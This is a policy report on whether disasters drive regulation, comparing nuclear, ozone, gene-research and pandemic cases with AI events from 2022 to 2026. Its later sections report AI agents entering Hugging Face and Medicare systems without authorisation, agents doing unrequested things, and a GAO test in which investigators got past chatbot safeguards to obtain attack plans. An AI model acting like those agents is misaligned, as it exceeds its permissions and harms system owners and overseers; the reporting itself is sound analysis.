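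On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine lost control of a reactor during a test for which they had disabled its automatic shutdown. Explosions tore the reactor open, and it released large amounts of radioactive material for about ten days. By July, 28 people had died from radiation exposure, and experts later projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the most exposed groups. Wind carried some of the material across Europe, and monitors in Sweden detected it before the Soviet government told other countries about the accident.

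Five months after the explosion, the IAEA's members adopted two conventions. One requires countries to notify others of an accident that could send dangerous amounts of radioactive material across a border, and the other sets out how countries ask for and provide help. Both were in force within a year. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties to the first, including four international organisations.

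Political will was only one reason for this speed. Burns points out that the negotiators started from the guidelines of 1984 and 1985 and limited themselves to notification and assistance, which were easier to agree on than safety standards for reactors. They also worded the obligations so loosely that governments could largely decide how to comply. Carlton Stoiber, another nuclear lawyer whom Burns quotes, complained that the conventions were full of "weasel words". The legislative delay after Chernobyl was five months for a duty to warn other countries, but eight years for a treaty on the safety of the plants themselves, the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety.

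The third accident began on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami cut power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Three reactors melted down. The accident received the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale, but in September the IAEA's members endorsed only a non-binding action plan. The IAEA's *International legal framework for nuclear safety* credits the response with improving peer review under the existing conventions. Switzerland proposed a binding amendment to the 1994 convention, but the United States and others opposed it, and in 2015 the parties adopted a declaration instead. Some national governments did more. Japan created a new regulator in 2012, and Germany passed a law in 2011 to close its remaining nuclear plants.

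### Why only Chernobyl led to treaties

The IAEA probably explains why the treaties that followed Chernobyl took months to negotiate rather than years. Both Cold War blocs already belonged to it, and its staff understood the engineering and knew how to draft a treaty. Without it, Sweden and the Soviet Union would have had to agree on where to negotiate before discussing anything else. Chatham House similarly observes that crises more often activate existing ways of governing than create new ones. The IAEA's existence cannot explain why Chernobyl led to treaties and Three Mile Island did not, however, because it was founded in 1957, before both accidents.

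Cross-border harm better explains the difference. Ships and aircraft had long been subject to binding international safety rules because they travel between countries. Nuclear plants stay in one place, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA report that governments had therefore treated their safety as a domestic matter. Chernobyl's fallout reached other countries, which made that view hard to defend. Very little radiation escaped from Three Mile Island, and the wind carried most of Fukushima's fallout over the Pacific.

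But the accidents differed in other ways. By 2011 the main treaties already existed, so Fukushima exposed a smaller gap in the law. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, supported stronger international rules within three weeks of the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, perhaps partly to repair his government's reputation. Three accidents are too few to show how much each difference mattered.

According to the IAEA's lawyers, there were no conventions before Chernobyl because officials thought a binding text would take too long. Cold War tensions, which Chatham House claims had blocked the conventions, may also have contributed. The officials turned out to be wrong, because once governments wanted a binding text, they turned voluntary guidelines into obligations within months. Chernobyl is therefore good evidence that a shock can speed up a treaty.

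### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published a hypothesis about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom comes free again after destroying an ozone molecule, so it can destroy many thousands. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

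Although nobody had yet measured the predicted loss of ozone, the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway soon took similar steps. International rules were harder to agree on. The Americans and their allies wanted other countries to copy the ban on spray cans. The European Community wanted to limit production capacity, which its companies were not yet using in full. Each side was asking the other to make sacrifices while giving up little itself.

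On 22 March 1985, 20 countries and the European Community signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It committed them to cooperate on research and exchange information but did not require them to cut CFC production. They also agreed to keep negotiating about CFCs, aiming to sign a protocol in 1987.

The ozone hole became public less than two months later. On 16 May, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly a third. No model had predicted a loss that large. The Montreal Protocol of 16 September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, gave poorer countries an extra ten years, and restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

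Before the discovery of the ozone hole, governments had agreed on a binding framework, a forum for negotiations and a target year for the protocol, but not on any cuts. It is unclear how much the hole influenced their later decision to make cuts. Farman and his colleagues suspected chlorine, but other scientists proposed explanations based on air currents or the sun. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that negotiators had relied on models of global ozone loss and had set the hole aside because its cause was uncertain. Scientists announced the most convincing evidence about the cause only after governments signed the protocol.

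Other pressures also pushed governments towards an agreement. An environmental group had sued the US government, which then had to decide on domestic CFC rules by 1987. American companies did not want to face limits that their foreign competitors could avoid. DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986. It had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but stopped most of this work around 1980, because substitutes would cost more than CFCs and few customers would buy them unless the law required it.

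The ozone hole probably made inaction harder to defend, even if diplomats kept it out of the formal talks. Its influence is easier to see after 1987. Once scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the hole, governments agreed in 1990 to stop producing the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 industrial countries brought the deadline forward to 1996. The protocol already provided for scientific reviews and tighter limits, so governments did not need to negotiate a new treaty.

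The legislative delay is 28 months if the ozone-hole paper was the trigger and 13 years if the original hypothesis was.

### Gene research and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and have bacteria copy the result, which they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a type of bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents, and Berg put off the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people.

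In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the second would add DNA from animal viruses. The scientists acknowledged that the danger was hypothetical. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

About 150 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead with safeguards matched to the estimated risk. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants advised against the most dangerous experiments.

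The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much American biology, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. A university could lose its funding if it broke them, but private companies were free to ignore them. Congress considered more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, several of which would have covered companies too, but passed none. Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, passed a local law in 1977. Britain required laboratories to notify its safety regulator from 1978. The NIH then began to relax its guidelines as scientists gained experience and the accidents they had feared did not happen.

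Asilomar is a good example of restraint without a shock. Someone who believes government needs a shock could argue that the first successful gene-splicing experiments were a harmless demonstration, like Sputnik, but few people outside biology noticed them at the time. Smallpox escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people, which made British officials more cautious about dangerous microbes, but the escape did not involve recombinant DNA.

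The gene research example may be hard to copy. Few laboratories could do the work, most of them relied on public money, and a delay of several months did them little harm. Biologists also had an incentive to write their own rules before politicians wrote stricter ones. The failure of the bills in Congress fits the weaker claim that a shock makes action more likely, since an accident in 1977 might well have helped one pass.

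### COVID-19

COVID-19 was the largest shock in this section but did not produce the strongest rules, which suggests that the size of a shock does not determine the response. Chatham House reports more than 7 million official deaths and cites estimates of 19.2–36.3 million excess deaths. During the emergency, governments closed businesses and paid for vaccines, but each mostly followed its own plan. They have found it much harder to agree on how to prepare for the next pandemic.

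SARS, a related disease that spread in 2003, killed fewer than 800 people. COVID-19 killed about 9,000 times as many by the official count. In 2005, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted new International Health Regulations, which oblige governments to report possible international emergencies within 24 hours of assessing them. Members had asked for a revision in 1995, so work was already under way when SARS appeared.

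WHO's members amended those regulations in 2024, adding a new level of alert called a "pandemic emergency". The changes became binding on most countries in September 2025, but the United States rejected them. At the World Health Assembly in May 2025, the members also adopted a Pandemic Agreement, which has no legal force yet. Countries cannot sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*.

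Under the annex, governments would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens in return for fairer access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. According to the Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries want users to have anonymous access to the sequences. The article argues that poorer countries could then hand over their data with no guarantee of getting vaccines in return, because nobody would know which companies had used it.

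Talks in July 2026 ended without consensus. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports the same result in September, and adds that some delegations saw no reason to rush because the stakes were so high. In November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target, more than seven years after WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency.

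Chatham House blames disputes over the origin of the virus, distrust of experts, a weak WHO, and governments that put their own populations first. The burden the rules impose also matters. The Early Notification Convention mainly requires governments to share information, which is a light burden. The annex could require companies to give up some of their vaccines during a pandemic, when their home governments want the doses most. The Outer Space Treaty also required little of its main signatories. Governments seem to agree quickly after a shock when the rule requires little of them, and a larger shock does not necessarily make a demanding rule more acceptable.

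### Do the proposed conditions for success hold up?

Chatham House suggests four factors that determine whether a crisis leads to effective rules. People have to see the event as a shared crisis rather than an isolated failure. Somebody needs enough recognised authority to make decisions quickly. Institutions or legal powers must already exist to carry them out. And the main governments and companies need similar enough incentives to keep the reforms in place.

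A second list, from the debate about AI warning shots, has five conditions for an international agreement:

- an institution with technical expertise that can bring countries together
- a clear cause
- harm that crosses borders
- political incentives that favour cooperation
- a solution that is ready to use

Both lists include institutions and incentives. Chatham House's gives more weight to how people interpret a crisis and who takes charge, while the other gives more weight to the kind of harm and, like Kingdon, to whether somebody already has a proposal.

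Neither list has yet been tested on new cases. Chatham House derived its factors mainly from the financial crisis, COVID-19 and WannaCry, a 2017 computer attack that infected more than 200,000 machines in a day and disrupted British hospitals. The five conditions come from Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone layer and COVID-19. Both sets of cases include failures, which makes them better than a list of disasters that led to laws, but an explanation should also work on cases it was not based on.

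Even some of the cases behind the lists don't fit them well. Scientists had not established the cause of the ozone hole when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, although the general theory about CFCs was well developed. Chatham House adds later in its chapter that shocks are more likely to produce lasting solutions if they harm all major powers equally. COVID-19 came closer to meeting that condition than Chernobyl, which did most of its damage in the Soviet Union and hardly affected the United States.

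It is also too easy to decide afterwards whether a condition was present. Chatham House explains WHO's failure partly by its lack of enforcement powers, but the IAEA could not force countries to run their reactors safely in 1986 either. The paper counts WannaCry as a success because Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, while acknowledging that the attack produced "minimal international governance". Yet it judges COVID-19 mainly by the international response. "Political incentives that favour cooperation" is the hardest condition to test, because the clearest sign of such incentives is that governments cooperated.

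The railway accidents are a small test of the five conditions on new cases, if the conditions can apply to domestic law. Britain had inspectors and a ready remedy before Armagh, and the United States had neither before Ashtabula. This fits the conditions, apart from the one about borders, but anyone who applies them already knows what happened. A better test would have researchers score the conditions for a large set of shocks without knowing the outcomes.

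The Outer Space Treaty and the Vienna Convention both met several of the conditions without an immediate shock. If these conditions can produce a treaty without a crisis, they may matter more than the crisis does, and a shock may mainly affect when governments act and how far they go.

### Sorting the cases

In the table below, a shock is an event that was sudden and widely noticed. Binding action means a law, regulation or treaty with legal force, or a rule that people had to follow to keep public funding. Some events appear twice because governments responded differently at home and abroad, or agreed to one measure but not another. The Montreal Protocol is the hardest to place because it followed the discovery of the ozone hole, but governments had already planned to negotiate it.

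A shock is not necessary, since several binding rules were adopted without one immediately beforehand. It is also not sufficient, since some of the largest shocks led to no binding rule of the kind advocates wanted. The table covers mostly famous cases, so it cannot show how much a shock raises the chance of action.

| | Binding action | No binding action |
|---|---|---|
| **Shock** | Armagh: British railway safety law, 1889<br>Sputnik: laws to expand space and education programmes, 1958<br>Three Mile Island: American safety rules, 1980<br>Chernobyl: two conventions, 1986<br>Ozone hole: Montreal Protocol, 1987<br>SARS: new health regulations, 2005<br>Fukushima: new Japanese regulator, 2012<br>COVID-19: amended health regulations, 2024 | Ashtabula: no federal safety law<br>Three Mile Island: no treaty<br>Fukushima: non-binding international plan<br>COVID-19: Pandemic Agreement still not open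 for signature in November 2026 |
| **No immediate shock** | Interstate Commerce Act, 1887<br>Safety Appliance Act, 1893<br>Outer Space Treaty, 1967<br>American gene research guidelines, 1976 (for publicly funded work)<br>American ban on most CFC spray cans, 1978<br>Vienna Convention, 1985 (no required cuts) | Proposed treaty on nuclear emergency assistance, 1960s<br>American bills on gene research, 1977–78<br>Proposed international cuts in CFCs before May 1985 |

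## What governments did after AI's own shocks, 2022–2026

Three AI events since 2022 were sudden and widely noticed enough to count as shocks: the releases of ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and the discovery in 2026 that AI agents had entered real computer systems without permission. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision.) Governments responded to all three, but most of the binding responses used existing powers or built on bills already under way, and three American states passed AI safety laws before the 2026 incidents became public.

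### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It was a harmless demonstration, like Sputnik. Specialists already knew the technology from GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. But ChatGPT was free and easy to use, so millions of people discovered within weeks that a computer could write essays and code on request. Pew Research Center surveys found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023.

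The quickest binding responses came from governments that already had suitable laws or were writing them. Italy's data protection authority used European privacy law to block ChatGPT for about a month from 31 March 2023. China had approved rules on AI-generated media five days before ChatGPT's release and added rules for generative AI services in August 2023.

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, 11 months after the release of ChatGPT. The order required companies to share safety-test results. This requirement was binding because it rested on a 1950 defence production law, but a later president could cancel it without Congress. ChatGPT probably influenced the order. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, key officials became increasingly concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release. However, the administration had introduced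 its chip export controls a month before ChatGPT, and a government commission had called for tighter controls in 2021.

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a non-binding declaration that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. So many governments probably would not have attended such a summit before ChatGPT's release. Britain and the United States also set up institutes to test advanced models, but the institutes relied on companies agreeing to take part.

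The European Union made the most lasting binding change. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT. The proposal mostly regulated AI systems by their purpose, such as recognising faces or screening job applicants. This suited ChatGPT badly because its underlying model could do many different tasks. National governments had started drafting provisions on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT, but the European Parliament pressed for much more detailed ones in 2023. The final Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

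ChatGPT probably strengthened these rules, but it helped that a bill was already before the Parliament. The Act became law in August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began a year later. The Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until August 2026, 44 months after ChatGPT's release.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 on 20 January 2025. The model performed about as well as OpenAI's best public model on many reasoning tasks, apparently at a much lower cost. DeepSeek also published the model's weights (its trained parameters), so anyone with enough hardware could run and modify it. On 27 January, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value.

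DeepSeek was an accelerating shock because it made Americans fear losing their lead in AI. But it probably didn't cause the Trump administration's push to speed up AI development, which began before the shock hit markets. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day DeepSeek released R1, and the Republican platform had promised the previous July to revoke it. On 23 January, four days before Nvidia's shares fell, Trump ordered officials to write a plan for American leadership in AI.

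Transformer reports that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said R1 showed Trump was "right to rescind the Biden EO". Sacks was justifying a decision Trump had already made. The AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster, discouraging state regulation and buying more AI for the government. DeepSeek probably made these proposals easier to defend. Sputnik had a larger effect on policy, because it pushed Eisenhower into measures he had not wanted.

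Some governments quickly restricted DeepSeek. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data within ten days of R1's release, and Australia banned its products from federal government devices on 4 February. These decisions were new and binding, but they addressed the risk that a Chinese company would expose users' data rather than the dangers of advanced AI in general.

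### The agent incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, disclosed a breach of its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that an autonomous agent built on its models was responsible. It said the breach happened during an internal test that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Also that year, AI agents reached the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorisation.

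More cases came to light over the summer. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of episodes in which agents had done things nobody asked for, and OpenAI had paused training for the second time since July. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article based largely on New York Times reporting, describes governments' response as mostly "debating, drafting and waiting".

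#### Laws that came first

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Illinois's SB 315 became law on 6 July 2026, ten days before Hugging Face's disclosure.

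No disaster prompted these laws. SB 53 grew out of a stricter California bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety testing of powerful models before release. Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024 after heavy lobbying, including a campaign warning that it would let China take the lead. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 adopted many of their ideas. SB 53 came almost three years after ChatGPT, and if the state laws count as a late response to it, so does nearly any AI law since 2022.

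The European Commission's new powers over general-purpose models began 17 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, but legislators had set that date in 2024. Meanwhile, an EU law that took effect on 27 July postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review.

Australia proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI in 2024, but in December 2025 it decided to rely mainly on existing laws and a new AI safety institute. The Medicare incident exposed a possible weakness in that approach. Unauthorised access to a computer was already a crime, but the offence requires that a person intended the access, which may be hard to prove if nobody told the agent to do it.

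#### What came afterwards

The clearest result of the incidents was a bill in Congress. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could face fines of $20 million a day.

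The bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill applies to systems offered to customers and to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face breach began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The EU's AI Act largely exempts research and testing before release, and Parekh reports that this left the breach in a grey zone. A law drafted within days of a shock can easily miss what went wrong, but the AI Act took years to draft and has a similar gap.

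Lieu could not find enough support for a vote, and his bill was still in committee in late November. Other AI bills were also waiting. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had drafted one on safety testing in April, before the breach. On 15 September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Two weeks later, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before November's elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

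California adopted more AI laws in September. Legislators there must normally introduce bills by February, so most of these laws probably began before the summer's incidents, though legislators can rewrite a bill late in the session.

The Trump administration preferred agreements to laws. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord in which the companies promised to have internal teams and external auditors assess the safety of their models. On 4 October, he announced a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

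The force started work later that month on a 120-day timetable and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Congress had not made such reports mandatory. On 3 December the White House announced the accord's first deadlines (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal controls in place a month later. They would only "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but they add no legal penalty for breaking it.

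On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States also announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents. It resembles the direct link that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. The incidents may have made the channel more useful, but they were not its only cause. Transformer reported that the two governments were already considering official talks on AI earlier in 2026.

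On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The agency enforces competition and consumer protection law, and its investigation could lead to binding orders under existing law. However, Axios reported that the investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach.

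| Shock and what it revealed | Government action | Binding? | Already planned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: anyone could use AI for a wide range of tasks | Biden's executive order, 2023 | Partly, until January 2025 | Mostly new |
| | Bletchley declaration, 2023 | No | New |
| | EU rules on general-purpose models, 2024 | Yes | The bill was, but much of this part was new |
| DeepSeek: a Chinese company was close behind American ones | AI Action Plan, 2025 | Mostly not | Yes |
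| | Restrictions on DeepSeek in Italy and Australia, 2025 | Yes | New, under existing powers |
| Agent incidents: AI could enter real systems without permission | California's laws, September 2026 | Yes | Probably, for the most part |
| | White House accord and Super Intelligence Force | No | New |
| | US–China channel | No | Under discussion earlier in the year |
| | Federal Trade Commission investigation | Could lead to binding orders | Yes |

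The accord came 75 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, about as long as Parliament took to pass its railway safety law after the Armagh crash. By 4 December, 141 days after the disclosure, Congress had not passed a law on advanced AI. It is too early to call this a failure to respond, because Congress took about 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez spill. But the new federal action has so far been voluntary, and most of the binding safety rules come from laws or plans that predate the incidents.

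### Why the Trump administration opposed restraint

Trump's main argument is that regulation would hurt innovation and let China catch up. He also sees the AI industry as an engine of the American stock market, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). He has called warnings about AI safety a "hoax", and at the United Nations in September he said the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI.

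The argument about China has some merit. An American rule that slows development binds American companies but not Chinese ones, just as neither side in the space race wanted to give up orbiting weapons alone. But an article in Transformer disputes that China is racing towards AGI at all. It points out that China's main AI plan focuses on using AI throughout the economy and does not mention AGI, and that Chinese companies invest far less than American ones. Even if the administration is right about the race, its argument applies better to a pause than to a duty to report accidents, which would barely slow anyone down. China also has binding rules for AI services.

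The economic argument is also stronger against a pause than against modest rules, because the economy had come to depend heavily on data-centre spending and a sudden halt could be costly. The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), a round-up of press commentary, quotes a writer in *The Atlantic* who noted that Trump's family business has invested heavily in AI, another possible motive.

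The administration has still taken some action on AI. In March 2026 it asked Congress for legislation to protect children, limit electricity costs, respect copyright and prevent censorship, focusing on such harms rather than loss of control over AI. The government also tests advanced models before release. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, a newsletter that advocates stricter rules, complains that this testing is secret and voluntary and that the centre responsible has only about $10 million a year.

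Other Republicans disagreed with Trump. Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah pursued state rules, and several Republicans in Congress co-sponsored safety bills. The administration had tried to discourage state AI laws with an executive order in December 2025, but only Congress can replace them with a national law.

### Did AI cause the November outages?

A series of computer failures in November 2026 at first looked like the large AI disaster many people had predicted. Several Microsoft services went down on Thursday 12 November. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped takeoffs nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Airlines cancelled nearly 20,000 flights. United Airlines and several large banks had failures on Monday, and on Tuesday the National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal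 network for classified messages.

*NSA's internal communications system goes down* (Richman and Worcester, 2026) reports that the NSA blamed its outage on "scheduled routine maintenance". The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said an unnamed person in the technology industry had told him that AI was behind the outages because it worked too fast for older systems. That was second-hand speculation, but Clayton soon gave a more specific explanation. He attributed the NSA outage to patches for a software flaw that people had found using AI the month before, according to HeadTopics' *NSA network disrupted as tech outages hit US agencies, airlines and banks*.

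AI tools were finding software flaws much faster than before, and organisations hurried to fix the flaws before hackers could exploit them with similar tools. Bank of America had 3,000 of its own staff and 1,000 hired contractors working on flaws that an Anthropic model had exposed. With so many fixes to install, technicians had less time to check what else each one might break. In *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the NSA and bank failures to badly installed patches.

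AI was probably an indirect cause in the NSA and bank cases. The evidence is inconclusive because it comes from officials and people who briefed Congress rather than from published technical investigations. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, makes the link sound more direct than the article does. Officials consistently said there was no sign of a cyberattack, and nobody has produced evidence that an AI agent went out of control.

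The link to AI is weaker for the other failures. Microsoft and the FAA both denied that AI was responsible, according to *The NSA’s Internal Computer System for Sharing Highly Classified Information* (Tangermann, 2026). The FAA traced the flight stop to two sites in Texas and Arkansas. Its contractor was using a new router at one of them, but the agency was still looking for the root cause.

The outages disrupted far more people than the Hugging Face breach, but the government treated them as minor. Trump told reporters that "things like that happen", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the failures were unrelated. But Hawley said that if it was all a coincidence, it was the greatest in the history of the world. After an explanation emerged, there was still no obvious law to pass. Rules on rogue agents would not have prevented a technician from installing a faulty patch, and a ban on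 using AI to find flaws might have left the systems open to attack.

### A government test of chatbots

On 18 November, a day after the NSA outage, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, released *Artificial Intelligence*. Its investigators had posed as ordinary users in spring 2026 and tried to get four chatbots to help plan attacks. They randomly assigned two to a bombing and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four refused some requests or triggered other safeguards, but the investigators bypassed these and got usable information from each in less than 12 hours. Experts helped them check the resulting plans, which GAO called largely viable.

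The test is good evidence that a determined user could get past these models' safeguards, but it does not show how much more dangerous the chatbots made that user. The investigators added outside research and their own experience to the plans, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). They did not compare the chatbots with an ordinary internet search. Some answers also contained inaccurate maps or ignored physical barriers, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). GAO agreed with Anthropic that four tests were too few for statistical conclusions. The companies said they had strengthened their safeguards since the spring.

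Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat who had requested the test, promised an early hearing on AI risks once she became chair of the Senate's homeland security committee. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) quotes her as saying that if Congress did not act, a major attack using AI was a question of "when – not if". In Kingdon's terms, the GAO report was an indicator rather than a crisis. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* reports that Kevin Walsh, a director at GAO, feared the work would "again come to the fore" only after someone had done something terrible with AI's help.

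### Public opinion, the election and Congress

Most Americans were uneasy about AI by the autumn. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast". In a New York Times poll, 61% of likely voters opposed building the data centres that power it. Neither result shows that the incidents changed people's minds. In a 2025 Pew survey, half of Americans already said they were more concerned than excited about AI, and people who oppose data centres may care more about electricity bills than about rogue agents.

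The midterm elections on 3 November changed the politics more visibly. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That month, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety, which plans to assess the causes of AI failures and advise Congress on how to respond.

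A scandal about chips produced faster binding action than the agent incidents had. On 29 October the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and already faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in foreign data centres, and a week later it put Megaspeed and six other companies on a trade blacklist.

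The department had a head start, because it had investigated Megaspeed for months in 2025 and already had the legal power to control exports. Still, the federal government imposed binding restrictions to protect its lead in AI within four weeks of a report about China. More than four months after the Hugging Face breach, it had imposed none on how American companies test their agents.

Bills in Congress became stronger. In June, a draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state AI rules for three years. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI by 4 December, and none would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

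| Bill | Who would check models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Could limit how fast models' capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before releasing a model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

It is hard to tell how much of this change the incidents caused. Trahan published the outline of her revised bill, which would let states keep stronger laws, on 19 November, four months after the Hugging Face breach but only 16 days after the election. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that she was more optimistic about a federal law than she had been a year earlier, because the public was more engaged and states were passing their own laws. Her account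 suggests that laws passed without a disaster may help bring about later laws.

A federal law was still far from certain. The Associated Press found no clear agreement in Congress on what it should contain. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member voted. Even with every Democrat, supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A law might also take a long time to have much effect. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would begin only after 18 months.

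### Executives expect a major incident

Many people in the AI industry expected a much larger shock. Curi (2026) reported on 9 October, in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately preparing for the public reaction to a catastrophe. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many insiders told her they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months, roughly between April and October 2027. The companies also wanted to influence the laws that would follow.

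The prediction deserves some weight, because these people see incidents and test results that outsiders do not. But the article does not say how many insiders Curi spoke to or how they chose the time range, and people who already fear a catastrophe may be more willing to predict one. OpenAI told her it did not treat its scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

Greg Jensen, chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, said in September that history suggested "we're not going to do anything" until "the AI starts killing people", according to Common Dreams. The state laws and the EU's AI Act already contradict this if "we" means governments in general, but as a prediction about Congress, it was still plausible in early December.

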